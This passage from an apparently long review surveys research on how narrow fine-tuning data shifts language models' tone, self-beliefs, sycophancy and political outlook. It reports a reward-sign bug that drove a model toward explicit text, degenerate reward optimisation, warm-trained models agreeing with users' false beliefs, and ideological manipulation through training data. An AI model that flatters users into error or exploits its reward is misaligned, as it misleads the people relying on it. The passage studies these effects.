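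Sentiment nevertheless affected the network's predictions less than any other label. Ficler and Goldberg measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 23.3 with correct labels, 27.5 with the label for personal voice reversed, and 24.3 with the sentiment label reversed. The effect of sentiment was small partly because every sentence was labeled with the score of its whole review, even if it was a kind sentence in a hostile review.

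They also compared the labelled network with separate networks, each trained only on sentences that fitted a given description. With one or two requirements and plenty of data, the separate network often predicted better. With more requirements, it had fewer sentences to train on, and the labelled network predicted better because it could learn how negative sentences are worded from examples of every length and theme. Feldman and colleagues' five separate models had one requirement and 50,000 reviews each, which are conditions where separate networks do well.

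A model trained with labels can also combine properties it has never seen together. Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both about the plot and in a personal voice from the training data, retrained the model, and asked it for that combination. Every generated sentence contained "I" or "my", and 82.4 per cent were about the plot, compared with 97.8 per cent when the training data included the combination. The network had therefore learned the two properties separately, at least in part. The generalisation is modest, though, because both properties came from film reviews and the test for personal voice required only a pronoun.

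*The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) tested whether the rating itself was responsible for the tone of generated reviews. Changing a product's rating from five to one lowered the reviews' sentiment, while cutting the price or changing the brand from Apple to Samsung had no significant effect.

### Rewarding negative text

All the methods so far teach a model to imitate. A developer can instead let the model write, score the results and reinforce whatever scores well. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), people picked the most positive of four continuations of a passage from a book. They preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time.

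During this work, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward and of the penalty that kept the model's language natural. The model still wrote fluently, but it was now trained to get the lowest possible score. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such passages. This showed that the reward, which was meant to measure sentiment, also reflected other things the raters disliked.

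Imitation has a natural stopping point, the proportions of the corpus, and reward has none. If the reward is the log-probability that a classifier gives to "one star", the best possible text is whatever the classifier finds most extreme, even if no customer would write it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[R(x)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

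Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original model, $R$ the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this is proportional to

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, P(\text{one star} \mid x)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and the ideal result is the original model's one-star reviews, according to the classifier. This is close to the goal of training on a one-star corpus. With a smaller $\lambda$, extreme reviews make up a larger share of the result. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a review that the classifier gives a 90 per cent chance of being one-star becomes nine times as likely as a 30 per cent review that was equally common under the original model, instead of three times as likely.

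Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDRF*, trained a diffusion language model on Amazon fashion reviews. This kind of model fills in blanks across the whole text instead of writing from left to right. When they removed the penalty and used only the one-star reward, 906 of 1,000 samples repeated words like "junk", "garbage" and "zero stars" until they hit the length limit. With a penalty, every sample ended and read like a review.

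Both versions of the model went beyond imitating one-star reviews and exaggerated their complaints, although the penalty preserved the format. The classifier gave real one-star reviews a 39 per cent chance of being one-star, averaging by log-probability, compared with 96 per cent for text from the model with the penalty and 99 per cent for text from the model without it. Gromadskii and colleagues also used the statistics of a trained model to measure how far each set of texts was from real one-star reviews. The distance was 28.8 without the penalty and 10.9 with it, but only 2.5 for the original model, which hardly ever wrote a one-star review.

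### Steering a large model with two small ones

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found a way to use review-trained models without letting them write. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 5,000 positive film reviews, the "expert", and another on about 4,700 negative ones, the "anti-expert". The reviews were mostly a sentence long, and even the largest copies took only about three minutes to train. A third model, untuned, does the writing, and at each step the probability of the next token $x$ becomes proportional to

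$$P(x)\left(\frac{P^{+}(x)}{P^{-}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P$ comes from the untuned model, $P^{+}$ from the expert and $P^{-}$ from the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. If the expert finds a word twice as likely as the anti-expert does, the word gains a factor of about 9 for positive text and loses the same factor for negative text.

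The division removes much of what the two small models have in common and leaves mainly their difference in valence. Both expect words like "film" and "cast", so the ratio for those words is close to one and they gain little probability. Comparing a one-star model with a five-star model, instead of with an untuned one, follows the same logic. When Liu and colleagues tried steering away from negative reviews without a positive expert, the effect was much weaker.

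Steering of this kind can also change what a text asserts. In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues used the two film-review models to rewrite sentences to be more negative. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became a claim that oat milk is toxic and bad for the environment. Neither small model had learned an opinion about oat milk from film reviews. The steering made favourable words improbable, and the sentence ended up making the opposite claim. This is only a hand-picked example, but it shows that a model can make a hostile statement about a new subject without having a hostile belief about it.

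### Tone beyond the reviewed goods

*DExperts* also includes a baseline close to the missing tram test. Liu and colleagues took sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens from ordinary web pages and kept 5,000 that the untuned GPT-2 continued positively about half the time. They used several models to continue these openings, including the positive and negative film-review models on their own, and measured fluency as perplexity under another GPT-2.

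| Method | Positive when aiming for positive | Positive when aiming for negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 50% | 50% | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on film reviews of one valence | 80% | 24% | 64–65 |
| Fine-tuned on varied web text of one valence | 77% | 33% | 31–33 |
| Rating label before the prompt | 62% | 38% | 36–44 |
| Expert and anti-expert together | 94% | 4% | 46 |

The results from the film-review models seem at first to settle the question. The prompts came from all over the web and did not ask for a particular tone, but the two models ended up 56 points apart.

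But the film-review models wrote poor text, and Liu and colleagues observed that they tended to steer everything towards films. If a sentence about automation turns into praise for a film, the classifier records a positive continuation, although the model has expressed no view of automation. Some of the 56 points therefore come from changing the subject. The classifier probably added to the problem, because it was trained on film reviews from the same collection as the two models and would have recognised their phrases easily. Human raters compared the combined method with several others but didn't judge the film-review models on their own.

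Liu and colleagues had selected the most positive and the most negative 2 per cent of a large web collection, so each corpus had one valence but many subjects. The models fine-tuned on these two corpora differed by 44 points and were almost as fluent as normal, but they mostly followed prompts that strongly suggested the opposite tone. On prompts that the untuned model always continued negatively, the positive web-text model produced 14 per cent positive continuations and the positive film-review model 44 per cent, although the web-text model had trained on more than a hundred times as much text. Training on one valence across many subjects seems to teach a tone that adapts to the prompt, whereas film reviews of one valence seem to teach a way of talking about films that overrides it.

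Other models trained on reviews have also changed the subject. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) gave several models a real review and had them write similar ones. A recurrent network given a review of a shirt described a restaurant. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive and negative reviews, after which 67 to 68 per cent of its outputs matched the sentiment of the review it was given, compared with 62 to 64 per cent before. When the corpus is mixed, most of the tone seems to come from the prompt.

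The model in the table comes from *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a 1.63-billion-parameter network with labels for sources such as Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. Rating labels had a weaker effect outside reviews. On web prompts, the difference between a five-star and a one-star label was 24 points. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that training on Amazon reviews generalises a little beyond reviews, although they conclude that it doesn't.

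In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a sentence with a requested sentiment, using either Yelp reviews or children's stories. A small Google model trained on stories followed the request more closely than one trained on reviews, both on stories (correlations of 0.74 and 0.59 between requested and measured sentiment) and on reviews (0.73 and 0.64). There were about fifteen times as many stories as reviews, so the amount of training data, rather than the change of domain, may explain both results. Masoudian and colleagues describe these tests as a check of robustness, not as evidence of generalisation. They also tested only whether a model can produce a tone when asked, not whether it takes on that tone unasked.

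No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on reviews of a single rating and then asked it ordinary questions about other subjects. The closest evidence is a 2021 baseline in which a small model that had never been an assistant continued the beginning of a sentence for at most 20 tokens. The baseline had no neutral control, and nobody checked whether the hostile continuations stayed on the subject of the prompt.

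The gap may exist partly because researchers stopped needing review-trained models. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) gets its positive and negative models by adding one sentence to the prompt saying that a very positive or very negative film review follows, and *Palette of Language Models* (2025) uses the same sentences. When papers do use a review-trained model, the task is still to make it write positive film reviews, as in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), which uses a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.

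## Experiments that separate tone from belief

One-star reviews are hostile in both tone and opinion. Wu and colleagues separated the two by creating training sets that are equally negative but express different beliefs about oneself. They took the beliefs from a theory of human depression, which they also used to decide where to look for effects outside the training data.

### Beck's cognitive model

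The psychiatrist Aaron Beck traced depression to core beliefs, which are rigid negative attitudes people hold about themselves and their relationship to the world. Beck thought that life events activate these beliefs, which then bias perception and produce automatic thoughts (Bottemanne, Frileux et al., 2025, *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression*). Intermediate beliefs, which are rules for a whole class of situations, lie between core beliefs and automatic thoughts. In examples from *Cognitive-behavioral correlates of pupil control ideology*, a teacher might believe "I am weak", follow the rule that students disobey gentle teachers, and think "I cannot handle this student" when one misbehaves.

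Therapists infer a client's underlying beliefs from the client's thoughts. In a 2021 post for the Beck Institute, Judith Beck describes a client who thinks "I won't be able to do it right" about his therapy homework and calls himself a wimp for not answering a friend's insult. She infers that he has a core belief of helplessness, which she uses to explain why he avoids homework, housework and close relationships. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on such thoughts would also acquire the belief and the avoidance.

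### Six sets of reactions

The researchers used three pairs of opposite beliefs, which were worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. For the training data, they combined 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, with questions like "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. GPT-4o wrote seven short first-person replies to each prompt together, one for each of the six beliefs and one neutral. In an invented example, someone who misses a train might react with "I can't even read a timetable" (incapable) or "Nobody will have waited for me" (unlovable). A filter rejected replies that named the belief or explained the speaker's thinking.

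The researchers then trained one adapter per belief on each of ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts were the same for every belief, and described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

To measure the result, three specialists with clinical experience wrote an inventory of 96 situations, 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's model. Each situation has a question and a forced choice between six replies, one per belief. Nine other clinically trained raters sorted the 576 replies by belief without seeing the key. They chose the intended belief 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing, and the majority was right about 539 of the replies. Fewer than 1 per cent of their judgements confused a belief with its opposite, but about 20 per cent confused beliefs of the same valence, such as worthlessness and being unlovable.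 Valence is therefore much easier to recognise in these replies than the particular belief.

Wu and colleagues also gave a shorter Chinese version of the inventory to 515 adults. Those who scored above the usual cut-off for depression chose negative replies on 36 per cent of items, compared with 19 per cent for everyone else. But people who favoured one negative belief at one level were hardly more likely to choose it at another level than to choose a different negative belief. In this mostly healthy sample, the inventory was therefore much better at measuring how negative people's reactions were than at identifying which negative belief they held.

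### How much of the shift is tone?

The training prompts asked only for automatic thoughts. Some of them also touched on feelings and on evidence against a belief, so Wu and colleagues left those two levels out of the analysis. That left five untrained levels:

| Level | What the items ask for | Shift towards the trained belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Core belief | A general description of oneself | 19–32 |
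| Intermediate belief | A rule of the form "if…, then…" | 19–31 |
| Coping | What the person does | 8–22 |
| Attention and memory | What the person notices or remembers | 8–21 |
| Attribution | Why the event happened | 10–24 |

Averaged over the five levels, the shift ranged from 14 to 24 percentage points across the ten models, so models that had chosen a given belief on 16.7 per cent of items before training chose it on 31 to 41 per cent afterward. The shift was about as large on the untrained levels as on the trained one.

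A general negative or positive tone would produce some of this shift. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose replies of the trained valence on about 77 per cent of items. If it had learned only a tone, it would have split these choices evenly among the three beliefs of that valence, and the trained belief's share would have risen 9 points, to about 25.6 per cent. It actually rose 23 points. By the same calculation, tone accounts for 7 of 19 points in Qwen3-8B and 8 of 17.5 in Gemma-4-E4B. So in all three models, between half and two-thirds of the shift was specific to the belief.

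Across all ten models, the trained belief accounted for 46 to 52 per cent of the choices that shared its valence, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. "Unlovable" was the exception among the six beliefs. Training on it raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points but choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. These are the two negative beliefs that the clinical raters confused most often.

Wu and colleagues also compared tone and belief in a regression. They predicted how much training changes the log of a reply's relative probability:

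$$\Delta = 0.18\,v + 0.36\,b + 0.17\,o$$

Here $v$ is +1 if the reply has the trained valence and −1 if it doesn't, $b$ marks a reply that expresses the trained belief, and $o$ marks one that expresses the exact opposite belief. Valence alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in a model left out of the fitting. Adding the belief raised this to 40 per cent, and adding the opposite raised it to 42.

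Tone and belief contribute about equally, which fits the calculation above. The paper describes the coefficient for belief as about twice the one for valence, but $v$ runs from −1 to +1, so going from the wrong valence to the right one also adds 0.36.

The third term means that a model trained on "incapable" also came to favour "capable" over the other positive beliefs. Training seems to have made the model negative about competence and also more likely to bring it up. The regression can't show that Beck's theory is right, since any theory that divides beliefs into the same three domains would fit equally well.

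### Ruling out simpler explanations

Wu and colleagues trained neutral adapters for three models. In all three, training on any of the six beliefs, not only "worthy", led to more choices of that belief than neutral training did. Shared wording between the training and test data wasn't the main cause of the shift. When the researchers removed the test situations and replies that most resembled the training data, their estimates for six models changed by at most 2.2 points.

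A model might instead infer the belief from the few training sentences that nearly state it. To test this, Wu and colleagues had two language models rate how easily a reader could infer the belief from each sentence, then trained separate adapters on the easier and harder halves. The harder half produced a smaller shift at the untrained levels (17 points against 22), but the shift at the trained level was smaller by the same proportion. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the harder sentences still contained some clues.

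The specific effect also depended on the consistency of the training set. Replacing some of the replies with ones expressing other negative beliefs reduced the effect by 6 points more than replacing them with neutral replies. Training on a mix of gloomy texts may therefore give a model a less definite outlook than training on equally gloomy texts that all express the same complaint.

### Whose thoughts are they?

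Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same sentences presented in four ways. The table gives the average shift at the untrained levels, in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entry in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
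| Example on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a format's effect depends on whether the model produces the reaction as its own reply. Differences in how well the models learned the sentences don't explain the order, since Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best and shifted least after training on it. Grammatical person doesn't explain it either, since the thought record is in the first person but had less effect than a report of Sam's thoughts. The formats also differ in other ways, so the conclusion isn't certain.

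Even with the worksheet, more than half of the effect remained, so labelling a sentence as an example doesn't make it harmless. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam somewhat more than their judgements of themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse. Both also changed their judgements of Jordan, who never appeared in training, by a similar amount. So a model trained to react as if it were incapable also became more likely to attribute such reactions to other people.

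### A direction for each belief

If the levels move together because they share a source, it should be possible to find something common to them inside the model. Wu and colleagues looked for an activation direction, a vector in the model's internal state that tracks a property. For each belief, they recorded the internal state just before the model's reply, with and without the adapter, on the 12 items about automatic thoughts. The average difference gave a direction $d$. They then added it to the internal state $h$ of the untrained model at a single layer:

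$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The experiment covered three layers and three values of $\alpha$. In seven of the nine combinations for Llama-3.1-8B, and in five of nine for each of two other models, applying the direction moved the untrained model's choices at the other levels specifically towards the right belief. The largest shifts for the three models were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points, or 30 to 60 per cent of the effect of training. A single direction calculated from automatic thoughts alone thus reproduces part of the effect on coping, memory and the other levels. Training with a different seed gave almost the same direction, so it isn't an accident of one run.

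Wu and colleagues then tried the reverse, removing from an adapter's weights the part specific to its belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the trained belief's share of the choices that matched its valence from 51 to 45 per cent. Removing the part specific to another belief of the same valence reduced that share only to 50 per cent. The belief evidently isn't confined to the part they removed.

### A preference that ignores the situation

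The adapters' effects depended surprisingly little on the situations in the test items. The "Say something." test showed that most of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B was a general preference for certain replies, and the remaining shift was no longer specific to the trained belief. Beliefs about competence did not have more effect in situations about achievement, and beliefs about being loved did not have more effect in situations about other people. In Beck's theory, events activate a belief, but these models seem to have acquired a standing preference for certain kinds of sentence.

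The preference carried over to other roles, but more weakly. When the models were given no role description, or the standard one of a helpful assistant, the shift was 44 to 88 per cent of its original size. When they chose an option with the same valence as the trained belief, all ten models still chose the trained belief more often than chance.

A mere preference for sentences about being incapable shouldn't affect a model's answers on a factual quiz, which doesn't include such sentences as options. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on tasks unrelated to the inventory.

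### Declining to answer

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added the option "I don't know". They predicted that the difference between "incapable" and "capable" would matter most here. Without the extra option, the two versions of each model answered about the same number of questions correctly. With it, the incapable version of Qwen3-8B gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3 per cent on questions both versions could answer, compared with 3.6 per cent for the capable version. Across five sets of adapters from three models, the incapable version's probability was 2.7 to 5.6 times the capable version's.

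Copying can't easily explain why the incapable belief makes models say "I don't know" more often. The phrase occurs in 4 of the 343 replies written from that belief and in 5 of those written from the worthless belief, which had less effect on the task. A general negative tone doesn't explain the increase well either, at least in Llama and Qwen. In those models, the incapable belief raised "I don't know" by 7 to 16 points over all questions, relative to its opposite, while the other two negative beliefs raised it by at most 3. In Gemma-4-E4B, the incapable belief raised it by 12 points and the other two by 7 and 6, so tone may account for about half of the effect in that model.

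Another prediction held clearly in all five sets. Models trained on "worthless" replies were less likely to choose replies in which they stated a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment, than models trained on "worthy" ones. The difference was 12 to 15 points in Llama and Qwen and 7 points in Gemma, and it was smaller for the other two pairs of beliefs.

The rest of the 17 measures fit the theory less well. Incapable models more often stopped trying after being told that an answer was wrong, but in Llama and Gemma the worthless models did so almost as often. Stated confidence and accuracy on social reasoning fell with all the negative beliefs, as expected if training had given the models a general negative tone. The unlovable belief had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and one negotiation result was the opposite of what the theory predicted. The theory's specific predictions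 were correct on a few tasks in two of its three domains. All of these tasks compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so they don't show how often an incapable model would decline to answer in an ordinary conversation.

The behavioural effects usually don't require fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt instead, sometimes with examples, and reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The two exceptions were tasks on competence in Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning produced the effect.

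These adapters also differ from those that cause emergent misalignment. In Llama-3.1-8B, each gave at most one misaligned answer in 800 free-form responses, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for adapters trained on harmful advice. The belief adapters still refused 94 to 100 per cent of harmful requests. But the neutral adapter, which expressed no particular belief, was less likely to suggest that users in distress seek help, by 33 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. Learning to speak like an ordinary person apparently caused this drop.

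All the training data were synthetic and in English, and each set expressed only one belief. Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or how the models respond to evidence against their belief.

### Training on choices without words

Every reply in these training sets still has a tone. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, removed tone from the training outputs. They gave two models 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with two healthy and two unhealthy options, and trained them to output only the number of an unhealthy option. One set of unhealthy options expressed depression, for example by turning down a party invitation so as not to bring everyone down. The other expressed paranoia, for example by closing the blinds because a neighbour glanced at the house.

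The models' language changed all the same. After "I feel", a Llama model trained on healthy choices put "grateful" first, with a probability of 0.40. The one trained on depressive choices favoured "tired", "sad" and "nothing". Milano and Marocco also gave Qwen-2.5-14B questionnaires on depression and paranoia, and measured the probability of unhealthy answers:

| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
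|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative choices of no particular kind | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |

In the fourth row, general negativity raised the depression score almost as much as depressive training did, so a high score doesn't show that a model learned anything specific to depression. The depressive model's low paranoia score is the evidence that it did.

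But the questionnaires resemble the training task, because both involve choosing from a list. The sentence completions don't have this problem, but there were only ten openings, and the Llama model's predictions also changed on unrelated factual openings, by more than half as much as on the psychological ones. The model never had to write the options, but it did read them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become gloomier without practising gloomy writing, but it doesn't show that this can happen without reading gloomy text.

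### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

Wu and colleagues kept the valence constant and varied the belief. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instead kept the content constant and varied the tone. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

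The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which require GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. Training on the rewrites therefore teaches some behavior as well as a tone, and validating people's feelings is similar to agreeing with them.

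The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but its main regression gives an average of 7.4. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

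Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid contradicting people. They checked several other explanations. The warm models largely kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. Adjusting for the warm models' shorter answers reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations isn't harmful in itself.

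But a cold rewrite isn't a neutral control, because directness may improve accuracy and hide any damage from fine-tuning. The missing comparison is a model trained on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied it, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three smaller models. The table gives the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in points:

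| Model and training replies | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. In two models, the warm replies lowered trivia scores by 4 points more than the originals did, but in the third the warm version scored higher. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

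The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion and trained them on almost ten times as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, where a model can't soften its answer to please someone. In their test of agreement with users, the Llama model resisted the user's view only 3.7 per cent of the time before this training, so warmth could hardly lower that rate. Their results therefore don't rule out that warm models give in more easily to a sad user with a mistaken belief.

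Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest the same. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched their tests, and wrote one version with warm answers throughout and another whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the warm version lowered accuracy on the three kinds of question in the table by at most 3 points. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the warm models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points, ending 7 to 29 points below those of models trained on the varied version. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The varied version also taught models to answer mistaken users firmly, and this practice in disagreeing may have helped their honesty more than the absence of warmth did.

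## Political, cultural and historical outlook learned from narrow topics

The beliefs in Wu and colleagues' experiments were all about the self, but a political outlook covers many subjects. People who agree about capital taxes often agree about prisons and school discipline too, even though a view on taxes doesn't imply a view on either. A model trained on answers about taxes might therefore pick up opinions about prisons. Researchers tested this first with openly political texts, and later with texts that hardly mention politics.

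### Openly political answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, collected about 6,000 questions on six topics, including guns, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 answers that shared a topic and a leaning, leaving out questions that touched on the other five topics. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers as −1 (left), 0 (neutral) or 1 (right).

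Both models moved in the trained direction on most of the other topics. Training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. Training Llama-2-7B on just 100 left-leaning answers about gender brought its scores on race and the economy close to −1. A substantial shift remained even when the researchers mixed 1,000 political answers into 52,000 general ones. The general answers alone also moved the model somewhat to the left, so they account for part of the leftward shift from the mixed data.

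The test made such shifts easy to find, because its prompt required an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when asked to pick one, but not how often it would express a political opinion unprompted.

Fine-tuning can also teach finer distinctions than left and right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models on positions from progressive left to conservative right, using tasks such as filling gaps in party manifestos. Training moved the models much closer to the intended positions, and explicit prompts added little. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found political leanings only in fine-tuned models, while base models looked neutral. It couldn't determine which stage of training the leanings come from.

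In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Chen and colleagues' data to find units in four models that respond to political slant on all six topics. Freezing these units during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20 per cent on average, so most of the spread must occur through other parts of the models.

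### Economics without party politics

Graham and colleagues asked whether texts that look harmless have the same effect. Their 200 economics answers are dry and defensible. The right-leaning answer to a question about the best tax base is consumption, because taxes on capital distort investment, while the left-leaning answer is capital, because the rich own most of it. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

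After training GPT-4.1 on one version, the researchers asked it about subjects from criminal justice to holidays. A model judge scored each answer's political lean from 0 (strongly right) to 100 (strongly left). For a model $m$, $\bar{\Delta}_k(m)$ is the average shift from baseline over all the prompts on a subject $k$. Breadth is the range of subjects on which this average differs significantly from zero. The researchers chose the subjects by hand, so the measure can miss changes on subjects they didn't include.

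The table shows some of the shifts in points, where negative numbers mean moves to the right. It includes two models trained on answers about music.

| Subject | Right economics | Balanced economics | Left economics | Right music | Left music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −32 | −11 | +20 | −30 | +20 |
| Environment | −25 | −10 | +17 | −31 | +13 |
| Health and medicine | −17 | −5 | +23 | −18 | +14 |
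| Personal relationships | −19 | −3 | +15 | −25 | +12 |
| Food and drink | −11 | −1 | +14 | −6 | +2 |

Training on right-leaning economics shifted the model's answers significantly on all ten broader subjects and all eight everyday ones, and training on left-leaning economics did so on 17 of the 18. Over the ten broader subjects, the right-leaning model moved an average of 20 points to the right, the left-leaning model 20 points to the left, and the model trained on balanced economics 5 points to the right. The left-leaning model was therefore further from the balanced model (25 points) than the right-leaning model was (15 points), but this comparison depends on the judge. The left-leaning model moved further from the original model when GPT-4o was the judge, and the right-leaning model did when Claude Sonnet 5 was.

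The academic style of the answers contributed to the shifts. When Graham and colleagues had the same arguments rewritten in a chatty assistant's voice, the average political shifts fell to 13 points right and 16 left, so most of the political effect remained. The right-leaning model's shifts on everyday subjects like shopping and leisure shrank much more, from between 5 and 20 points to at most 8.

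In the forced-choice version of the test, the original model picked the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time. This fell to 59 per cent after training on balanced economics and 42 per cent after right-leaning economics, and rose to 86 per cent after left-leaning economics. These figures average over both orders of the options. The first version of the test always put the right-leaning option first, and right-leaning training had made the model more likely to choose whichever option came first. This bias inflated the model's apparent shift to the right from 27 points to 38.

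Results were less consistent on questionnaires written by people. The Political Compass, an online test, places respondents on an economic scale where −10 is furthest left. GPT-4.1 started at −8.4. Training on right-leaning economics moved it to −4.0, but training on balanced economics moved it to −3.5, so on this scale the right-leaning slant added nothing to the effect of the topic itself. On a large set of American opinion-poll questions, the models were in the expected order, with the balanced model between the other two.

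### Country music and sports teams

The music answers don't discuss policy. One question asks for a choice between country and hip-hop. The right-coded answer is country because its storytelling "feel[s] real", and the left-coded answer is hip-hop as the most inventive genre of the last fifty years. After 100 such exchanges, GPT-4.1 moved an average of 22 points to the right or 15 to the left on the ten broader subjects, about as far as it did with economics.

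The right-coded music model also moved into the right-wing authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass, but neither economics model in academic style did. In a German voting-advice quiz, the original GPT-4.1's answers were closest to the positions of the Greens, while the right-coded music model's were closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. This happened even though the training answers drew on an American stereotype about who listens to country music.

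A musical taste with less obvious political associations had a less consistent effect. Graham and colleagues trained another model on the opinions of a classical-music snob. The model moved 19 points to the right on personal relationships and 8 points to the left on the environment, and its average shift was only 3 points to the right.

Training a model on sports team preferences did not shift its political views in a partisan direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams, one with 99 teams from the American South and the other with 98 from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. After training, both copies rated their support for nine political causes and institutions from 0 to 9.

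Training changed both copies' answers a great deal, and in much the same way. The original model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration-enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often rated it at 0. The copies also occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave it 9. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative cause, and of abortion, a liberal one. Anyone who had trained only the Southern copy could have wrongly taken its support for gun rights as a sign of a Southern outlook.

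When asked to explain their most unusual ratings, the copies sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests they may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model declines to do, or may have lost some coherence. The training answers were also only team names, whereas the music answers gave reasons that reveal something about the speaker. Many Southern states also have a coast, so the two lists of teams may not have suggested very different politics.

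### Extreme answers

A model's average political lean can shift without any of its answers becoming extreme, so Graham and colleagues tested for extreme views directly. They wrote 85 prompts inviting extreme right-wing views, such as racial theories of intelligence, and 85 inviting extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

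| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
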